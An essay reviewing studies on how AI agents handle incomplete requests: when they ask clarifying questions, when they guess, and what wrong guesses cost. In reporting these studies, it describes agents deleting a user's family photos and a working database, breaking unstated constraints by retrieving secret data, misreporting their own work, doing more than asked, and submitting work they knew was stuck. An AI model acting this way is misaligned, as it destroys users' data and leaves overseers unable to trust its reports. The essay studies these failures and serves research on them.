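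In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings were not just random noise. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Raters may be more or less consistent when they judge clarifying questions than when they judge harm.

The argument applies well to the customer list, because the rater has no shop and no mailing to send. The rater may choose the finished list only because it looks more like work. Showing the same rater what happened after each reply would help test this. If the rater then chose the reply that asked a question, the first choice was a poor guide to which reply was more useful.

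Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings are sound, particularly when one reply is clearly better. A rater may also choose the list because they dislike being questioned, as many users do. Training on single replies can't separate that dislike from ignorance of the problems a wrong guess will cause.

### Problems that never need a question

For maths problems with known answers, a program can replace raters. The model writes many solutions, the program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model gains nothing by asking for clarification, as with research agents trained on fully specified questions.

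In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the way models handle incomplete problems. They wrote 274 problems that lacked a necessary fact, such as the speed of a journey, or contained a contradiction. A model scores highest for asking for the missing fact, lower for giving a formula that leaves the fact unknown, and lower still for saying that the problem has no definite answer. It is penalised for guessing.

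| Model | Before this training | After training on complete problems | With incomplete problems added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 8.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2 | 5.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 6.2 | 53.6 |

Both Qwen models became much better at ordinary maths and much worse at dealing with missing information. The Llama model didn't get worse, but it had hardly any of this ability to begin with. For the last column, about 30% of the training problems were incomplete and the reward used the same ranking as the score, so the large gains partly reflect training for the test. The ranking also penalises stating assumptions, which is sometimes the best way to help a busy user.

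Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar effect on refusals. Training on solvable problems reduced how often models said "I don't know" to unsolvable ones, in some cases by more than 80%. Making one training problem in ten unsolvable largely restored this behaviour in three of the four models. Admitting ignorance isn't the same as asking, though, and Tong and colleagues found that models quickly learned to decline but only gradually learned to ask.

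A model that has stopped asking questions may also be hard to train to ask again. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) presents a method that rewards questions that make the right answer more likely. The method can only reward questions the model asks during training, so a model that asks none gets no signal that asking would have helped.

Newer models can be good at both reasoning and asking questions, but training a model to reason doesn't automatically make it better at asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) measured how far each model's conversations fell short of the best possible balance between understanding the user and being brief. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before it answers, did best, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, came second.

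### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues proposed correcting the ratings by letting the conversation continue. A rater answers the assistant's question, reads its next reply and judges whether that reply gives them what they wanted. Several raters do this for each request, because each rater may have meant something different by it.

Suppose five people ask who won the last football final, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. A correct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. A question followed by the right answer satisfies all five, so the method ranks the question higher. If all five had meant soccer, the two replies would tie. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages questions that make no difference.

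In the experiments, language models played the raters. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets of real Google searches, NQ-Open and AmbigQA, in which people had recorded the different answers a search could have. They tested three small open models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The measure, *F1*, compares a model's answers with the full set of answers that different users wanted, and counts both wrong answers and missing ones against the model:

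| Model's behaviour | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the answers they led to added between 4.4 and 5.6 points. But the two methods in the middle rows only chose between questions, so the experiment shows that single-reply ratings are bad at identifying useful questions, and doesn't test whether they favour answers over questions.

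Always asking also improved results for unambiguous searches. Zhang and colleagues take this as a further benefit of questions. It may also mean that the simulated users, who knew the right answer, gave hints that a real person couldn't.

Models that could choose whether to ask gained less. The Llama 2 version asked a question for 56% of the searches, but it identified the ambiguous ones only slightly more accurately than a model that asked equally often at random (53.7% against 52.1%). It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be right.

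*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The method then scores the whole conversation on whether the task succeeded and on another model's rating of how engaging it was, and subtracts points for length.

One of their examples shows the problem with judging single replies. A user wanted a program to split a text file into words. One reply was code that also lowercased the text and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked how the program should work. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A correctness check gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the scoring looked two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer led to a correct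 program.

The training raised the share of correct programs from 9.3% to 13.0%, compared with 11.0% for a model simply told to ask questions. In a study with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. But everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the study provides little evidence about people who want a result from a single request.

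### When training produces too many questions

Training made CollabLLM ask for clarification more often, even when a question was clear. On a separate test of ambiguity, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Part of the training reward was for being engaging, and a company that wanted longer conversations could give that part more weight.

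Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tried to prevent this by penalizing poor questions. Given a vague request, their agents had to find the right part of a program or research an answer, and could question a simulated user. Besides the reward for success, an agent earned 0.05 points if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have made the user do extra work. It also gained points for following the user's preferences, such as being questioned only at the start, and lost points for violating them.

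On the programming task, an agent rewarded only for success scored 56.8, and one with all three rewards scored 56.3. But the second agent avoided giving users unnecessary work in 76% of sessions, compared with 42% for the first. It asked about every vague request and rarely about precise ones. Without penalties for bad questions, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't easily answer. Rewarding success alone can teach a model to ask too little when its training problems include all the information it needs, and too much when it can question a simulated user without being penalized for taking up their time.

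Simulated users were also an imperfect guide to real ones. In a study with 33 programmers, the agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. Some still complained about generic or excessive questions. The training mainly improved the conversation, as the share of problems the agent solved rose only from 70% to 71%.

Recent models ask questions more often than most models in the early studies, but not always about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked one in more than 5%. Only 24% of all the models' questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already mentioned.

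### Convenience or profit

Models could learn to guess even if nobody who trained them wanted fewer questions. Rating single replies takes little time, because a rater only has to read one request and two answers. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, several raters have to answer each question and then read another reply. Simulating users saves the raters' time but takes more computing, which is why Wu and colleagues look only a few turns ahead. Maths problems are popular for training partly because a program can check the answers. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California, who had no assistant to sell, produced some of the effects described here with open models.

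Profit could still affect whether a company pays for better ratings once it knows that its current ones undervalue questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a team judged on speed would keep the cheaper ratings, but none of these studies shows a company making that choice or telling raters to mark down questions.

A company could also collect ratings from its own users, who know what they meant. This would catch some wrong guesses, but how many depends on when the company asks for the rating. On Friday afternoon the manager has a tidy list and might well give it the top rating. By the time the mailing fails, that rating is already in the training data.

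## Do AI agents ask when they should?

Instructions and training can both discourage agents from asking questions. To find out whether agents ask too little, researchers have to watch them work on tasks with missing information. Usually, researchers take a task with a known solution, remove a detail, and let the agent question a simulated user who has the full version.

For the shop's customer list, the full request might be "Clean up the list for Monday's win-back offer, and keep the customers who have stopped buying." The test version would end after "Clean up the list".

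Researchers then compare how well agents do with the full request, with the short request alone, and with the short request plus a chance to ask. If agents do much worse with the short request alone, the missing detail mattered. If they do better when they can ask, the questions were useful. Some tests also include complete requests, to catch agents that ask when nothing is missing.

### Do agents notice the gap?

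*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source programming projects. Each report comes with automated tests that show whether an agent has fixed the problem. GPT-4o rewrote the reports as short summaries that conveyed the general problem but left out what an agent would need to solve it.

In one experiment, six models received either a full report or a summary, chosen at random, and could question a simulated user. A mild prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear. A strong prompt told them that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary, and how often it asked about a full report that needed no question:

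| Model | Failed to ask, mild prompt | Asked needlessly, mild prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

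With the strong prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at both asking about summaries and not asking about full reports. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Deepseek asked less when the prompt encouraged it to ask more. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the best of the tested models at programming. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with a medium-strength prompt, failing to ask about only 9% of the summaries but also asking about 24% of the full reports.

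The summaries should have been easy to recognise as incomplete, because they had fewer concrete details, such as error messages or code, than people's vague reports usually do. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for a while and then asked would count as having failed to ask. They chose this limit because models that didn't ask early rarely asked later.

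### How much do questions help?

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agent to ask questions. They told the agent in the prompt that the user was holding back useful details and that it should ask for them. This wasn't enough for Qwen 3 Coder, which needed an extra step in which it could only ask questions.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked than with the summary alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%. These figures measure how well agents can use the answers when made to ask, not what users would get from agents that rarely ask by default.

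Claude Sonnet 4 got better results when it asked questions, but it took an average of 75 steps, compared with 65 when it didn't ask. Having the agent ask would therefore not have saved money on these tasks for a company that pays for the computing, unless the user would otherwise have sent the agent back to try again.

The number of questions mattered less than their content. Qwen asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Sonnet looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about technical details that the simulated user didn't know, and Haiku used the same three-question template for every problem.

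### Too many questions and too few

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to longer and more varied work. It used tasks from three existing tests, which cover online tool use, office work in a simulated software company, and programming. A language model picked out removable details about the goal, constraints, inputs or background in each request and deleted one or two of them.

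A deleted detail may not matter, so Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each shortened task several times. In some tasks the agents always failed without the detail, in some the results varied, and in some they always worked it out. The final set of 285 tasks includes all three kinds, so an agent can do badly by asking too much or too little.

How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the type of work:

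| Model | Online tools | Office work | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed every original online-tool task in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing, it completed 47% of the tasks, rising to 78% when it could ask questions. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 69% without asking questions and 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 79%, but it rarely asked questions and gained nothing from the few it did ask.

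Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the agents' questions. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of such trials, and Gemini 3 Pro in 27%. These shares leave out trials with no questions, so they understate how often the Gemini models asked too little. GPT-5.2 also asked too little in 21% of its trials with questions, which means it sometimes asked about the wrong things.

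In another experiment, Pu and colleagues used instructions closer to those that companies write. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and that it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Over 300 trials with online tools, it asked 124 questions, compared with 186 without the note. With the note, being able to ask raised the average share of each task it completed by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 23.3 without it.

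One short instruction removed a third of the questions and made the results worse. Over 300 trials, agents asked 62 fewer questions and scored 6.6 points lower, equivalent to losing roughly one whole task for every three questions not asked. A user who had to wait an hour for each result would probably have preferred to answer the questions.

When a different note said that the user was waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions instead of 186, but the gain rose only to 25.6 points. The 80 extra questions led to about one more completed task for every twelve asked. At that rate, a busy person might reasonably prefer the agent to guess.

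An agent should also ask more readily when a wrong guess could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this with 69 groups of tasks in which agents managed running software systems. The tasks varied in how clear the instruction was, how clearly it identified the target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. The agents were several set-ups of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode. They acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction didn't make the target clear, and signs that the damage could spread widely had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

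### Gaps that appear during the work

The manager's assistant might not know that lapsed customers are an issue until it opens the list and finds thousands of them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks designed around such late discoveries, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five missing facts, ambiguous phrases or contradictions. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but it doesn't specify how short a quick stop is.

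The agent can ask a simulated person questions at any time. If a question concerns one of the gaps, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it learns only that the question was irrelevant. To check that the gaps appear during the work, Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions without access to the database. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent allowed to ask only at the start would miss most of these gaps, however willing it was to ask.

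When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but when it had to ask for what was missing, it completed 39%. That was still the best result of the four models tested. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On programming tasks, Claude fell from 69% to 9% and GPT-5.4 from 67% to 1%.

These drops make the agents' questions look worse than they were, because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's actual result. Trinh and colleagues also discarded tasks that agents could often complete without asking, so the test leaves out the many requests for which a sensible guess is good enough.

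Agents asked unnecessary questions as well as failing to ask necessary ones. Only 54% of Claude's questions about the database tasks concerned a real gap. The figure was the same for GPT-5.4, but it resolved only 23% of the gaps. No model resolved even half of the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents know so much about common programming practice that they fill gaps with the usual choice, even where the project needs something else. This may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini models asked so rarely about the programming tasks in *LHAW*.

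### Noticing a gap and not asking about it

An agent may fail to ask a question because it doesn't notice that information is missing. If it notices and still doesn't ask, training or instructions may have taught it that habit. Wen and colleagues made a similar distinction when they sorted research agents' responses into those that asked, those that stated an assumption, and those that showed no sign of noticing the missing information.

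Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to measure the difference. They took 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and gave them to ten models in two ways. First, the models simply had to answer. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because there are several films with different actresses. Then the models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous. The results for five of the models were:

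| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification of ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Every model asked for clarification in fewer than 5% of the ambiguous cases. When told to look for ambiguity, most could identify it in a majority of these questions, so Su and Cardie conclude that the models often detect ambiguity without showing it. They suggest that training rewards direct answers more than admissions of uncertainty, though they didn't test this.

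The second column weakens their conclusion. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Much of its apparent ability to spot ambiguity was therefore a tendency to say yes. A model may also notice an ambiguity when prompted to look for one but miss it while working out an answer. And these were older chat models answering trivia questions, where a wrong guess does the user very little harm.

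The records of the agents' reasoning that Trinh and colleagues examined provide more direct evidence. In 45% of the cases they classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. The GPT models rarely stated that they were stuck. They usually formed a wrong belief about the task and acted on it confidently, and being able to ask made little difference to them.

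In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 also seemed to have a habit of not asking. It failed to ask about 81% of the summaries with the mild prompt but 9% with the medium one, so it must have been able to recognise many of the gaps it had ignored. Qwen 3 Coder's results are harder to interpret because it often filled gaps from its own knowledge of programming standards, sometimes correctly, and it was unclear with every prompt whether it had noticed the gaps.

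Training could cause either problem, but the two need different solutions. If the agent already notices the gap, a company could help a lot by changing the agent's instructions. If it doesn't, encouraging it to ask may only produce more needless questions, as happened with Llama.

### What happens with real users

The simulated users in these tests reply immediately, never leave, and know the answer to every question about a removed detail. A real manager may be on the way home, may not have decided what to do about lapsed customers, or may answer a question without reading it properly. The tests therefore show that agents often fail to ask when asking has almost no downside. Some of the questions they failed to ask would not have been worth asking a real user.

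In Anthropic's February 2026 study of real Claude Code users, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's text doesn't give the percentages, but the software company Cosmic puts them at 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for users' interruptions on those tasks, in *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026).

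These rates suggest that Claude takes some account of how uncertain it is, but they don't show whether it asked when it should have. In 1,000 such turns, Claude would have asked 164 times. That could mean it asked in 140 of the 150 turns that needed a question, or in only 100 of 400, missing 300 and interrupting the user needlessly 64 times. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it starts work, may affect the figures.

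The rate may also include stops unrelated to what the user wanted. Anthropic describes it both as the rate of clarification questions and as the rate of stops initiated by Claude. Of the stops Anthropic sorted by reason, only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Users' reasons for interrupting suggest what Claude failed to ask. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some of these interruptions might have been unnecessary if Claude had asked first. But users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, so the figure leaves out assumptions Claude made without telling them that they noticed later or never.

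Claude also makes many decisions that users could have made. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, Claude made about 30% of the decisions about what to do, including which approach to take and what would count as finished, and about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Many users were probably happy to leave these decisions to Claude, and the study doesn't show how many they would have made differently.

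Anthropic's figures also provide some support for fewer interruptions. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models may have needed less help, or the staff may have learned to write clearer requests. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, so at least one company that sells an agent has taught it to interrupt people.

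### Newer models

Most of these scores come from models that companies have since replaced. The models Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's February study ends in early 2026, so the low scores don't show how often the latest agents fail to ask.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 86 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Its simulated user could reject an answer or demand changes, with a writing style and reactions based on records of real users. When information was missing, the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Google's and Qwen's models more often made assumptions without saying so. If a model silently assumes that the user has a car, someone who relies on public transport might book a place to stay before finding out that the travel plan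 requires driving.

There can also be more than one reasonable way to respond when a request leaves out information. When a parent asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. A parent in a hurry might prefer GPT's answer, even though it is longer, because they wouldn't have to reply.

Song and colleagues also tried to change how two of Google's smaller Gemma models handled missing information, by telling each to adopt the response it used least. The larger model's use of that response rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of cases, while the smaller model's didn't change. The same method easily made both models fill their answers with decorative symbols. So a company that wants its assistant to handle missing information differently may need to do more than add a line to the system prompt, at least with models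 of this size.

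## What does a wrong assumption cost?

A wrong assumption can stop an agent from finishing a task, make the work more expensive, or produce a finished result that breaks a rule the user never mentioned. The outcome depends largely on what the user left out.

### Goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* starts from 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report, and makes one part of each request vague or removes it. That part may be the goal, a constraint, or the context (information the agent needs to produce the result, such as which data to use). Five models attempted every version three times with each of four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

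A program checked whether the agent completed the task, and whether it respected the constraints in the full request, including any that the agent hadn't seen. The table averages the results for vague and missing information:

| What was unclear | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal | 19.8% | 93.4% | 18.7% | 123,100 |
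| Context | 25.7% | 91.8% | 23.6% | 173,500 |
| Constraint | 74.9% | 25.7% | 16.8% | 132,000 |

An unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Some of the agents that didn't finish had behaved sensibly. They stopped to ask a question, nobody answered, and the run was counted as incomplete. When the goal was missing altogether, agents asked in 31.8% of runs.

Unclear context led agents to use about 66,600 more tokens per run, probably in part because they searched through several possible sources and compared them. They still completed only a quarter of the tasks.

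Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. This result matters most for the argument about commercial pressure, because a company that counts completed tasks wouldn't see the problem. Agents broke the constraints in the full request in 77.5% of the runs they completed with unclear constraints, compared with 5.6% of those they completed with unclear goals.

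Even someone who reads the result may not notice a wrong assumption. In one test, a DeepSeek model wrote a report from a website's access logs 12 times, six of them with a vague constraint. It broke the constraints in five runs, for example by retrieving security data that contained secrets, but all 12 reports were identical. Similarly, the shop's manager might not think to tell the assistant to keep customers' addresses private. The assistant could then correct the misspelt towns by uploading the whole list to a free website, and nothing in the finished list would show that it had.

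The experiment probably exaggerates this problem. In one task, agents had to find times for a meeting without opening certain protected material. In the version without this ban, agents were also told to use any validation material that seemed useful, and some of the protected material was validation material. An agent that opened it was arguably following instructions. Compliance was only 4.7% across all the tasks with missing constraints, compared with 46.6% with vague constraints. In the vague version of the meeting task, agents were still told not to retrieve anything clearly secret.

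Agents asked questions in only 5.8% of runs with vague constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing ones. An agent that doesn't know the goal may get stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a constraint can carry on without asking.

### Answers to a different question

A long research report has no simple test of completion, so Wen and colleagues measured how well research agents' answers covered what the user needed to know. They used a language model to remove details from nearly 900 questions in three existing tests, and checked its work by hand. The details removed were of the kinds that junior researchers in their study had often left out. They also applied this method to the junior researchers' reworded questions. GPT-4o could tell the results from the junior researchers' first wordings only 58% of the time in one trial and 54% in another, little better than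 guessing.

Three agents (DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools) answered the complete and shortened questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. When Wen and colleagues removed every important detail they could from the questions, scores fell by 60% to 65% on the largest test and by 26% to 53% on the other two.

This didn't show in the citations. DR Tulu's citations supported its claims about half the time, whether or not the question was complete. GPT-5.4's did so 71% of the time with complete questions and 69% with the shortest ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't give explicit citations.

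For example, one question asked about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with the inhaled drug tranexamic acid. When the mention of the operation was removed, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But agents sometimes guessed correctly. When the severity was removed from a question about treating moderate-to-severe eczema, DR Tulu still discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score.

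Removing the user's preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison, lowered scores less than removing the scope or replacing technical terms with general ones. On one test, DR Tulu averaged 0.457 with complete questions, 0.441 without preferences, 0.407 without scope and 0.358 without technical terms. But these scores may understate the importance of preferences, because the test graded reports against general criteria and a reference answer. A report could cover the right subject and score well without making the comparison the user needed for a decision.

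More surprisingly, in three of the four conditions, answers in which an agent stated an assumption lost more of their score than answers in which it noticed nothing wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and overlook it when the rest of the question makes the meaning fairly obvious. This is likelier than the idea that stating assumptions makes answers worse.

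Suppose that 80 questions have a small gap that lowers the score of any answer by 5 points, and 20 have a large gap that lowers it by 30. If an agent states assumptions only for the 20, those answers will lose six times as many points as the others, even though stating the assumptions did no harm. A fair test would use the same questions twice and choose at random when the agent states its assumption.

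The experiment also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, because no user was there to read it and correct it. If DR Tulu had stated that it would write about bleeding from the lungs, a surgeon could have corrected it in a few words. A surgeon who discovered the mistake only in the finished report would have to work out what had gone wrong, reword the question and wait for another long search.

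### When a correction comes too late

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly a correction loses its value, using 84 requests with missing details. They supplied the details later, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed when the request was complete.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. *Input* means the data the agent should use or where to find it.

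| Missing detail | Supplied at the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, programming | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, programming | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, programming | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the online-tool tasks, the user had to supply a missing goal almost immediately for it to help. In one task, the user wanted data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, instead of CSV, which spreadsheets open easily. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three had to discard three to five actions. By the 90% mark, all three had finished in the wrong format.

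Input kept some of its value for longer, perhaps because an agent can find the right table in a database by itself. Constraints made no difference on the online-tool tasks, which agents rarely solved even with the full request.

These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" usually meant after the first action or two. Programming tasks could be much longer, and there even a very late correction was better than none. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Each row of the table rests on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

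Late corrections also wasted work. On a set of office tasks, when the correction came at the 90% mark, 21.7% of the agent's earlier actions were ones it wouldn't have taken with the full request, compared with none at the 10% mark. That is an upper limit on the waste, because the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks to see when agents would choose to ask for missing information. The prompt warned them that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

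Asking about the goal at those points would have been too late to help much on the online-tool tasks. But the office tasks were so hard that, when the goal was left out of the instructions, agents solved only 20% even if they were given it at the start, compared with 12% if they never received it. The sessions don't measure how much agents lost by asking late.

### Wrong guesses and other mistakes

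Agents have caused serious damage in real use, but these cases support the claim about elicitation only if the agent guessed wrongly about what the user wanted. Agents also ignore clear instructions and make plain errors, which a clarifying question wouldn't necessarily prevent.

The venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Davidov said that it deleted a folder containing roughly 15 years of family photos. Futurism quotes the agent's explanation that its script had deleted a folder it took to be a separate, empty one. If that is right, the deletion was a plain error rather than a misreading of the vague word "organise", and asking how Davidov wanted the desktop arranged wouldn't have prevented it. Davidov had approved a permission prompt for deleting temporary Office files, dev.ua reports.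 The family recovered the photos with Apple's help.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's working database after mistaking it for a test copy, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups saved only part of the data. The agent was wrong about the system rather than the developer's wishes, though the developer could probably have told it which database was which. In a third case, the request was clear, but an agent asked to renumber pages accidentally deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

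All three cases show that agents can do serious harm, but none is good evidence that agents ask too little about what users want. Records of ordinary work are better evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. GPT-5.4 identified episodes where a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done, and a second check removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

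| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the project or system | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. In 44.1% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's wishes, the developer had left something important out of the request. For example, a developer asked for results on several pages, meaning that users should click from one page to the next, but the agent built a single page that loaded more results as users scrolled. Misreadings that involved such an omission make up about 12% of all episodes (0.441 × 27.0%).

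Agents often guess wrongly about what people want, but they break explicit instructions more often. In some of those cases, the agent asked too much rather than too little, because it kept asking for confirmation after developers had told it not to.

The 12% is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.4's judgments about why something went wrong matched the experts' in 72% of a sample. Tang and colleagues could also count only the problems that developers mentioned to the agent, so the data leaves out cases where a developer fixed the page without telling the agent or never noticed a wrong assumption.

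In 90.5% of episodes, the problem wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution in the logs, and in more than nine-tenths of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

### Who pays

Most wrong assumptions waste users' time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. They saved only 59.4% of the agents' code to their projects. In most of the remaining cases, the user had decided not to keep the code.

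Not all of this came from wrong guesses. Code may contain a bug, or a developer may try an idea and drop it. Some people also changed their minds during a session. Most sessions still went fairly well. A language model that read the conversations gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

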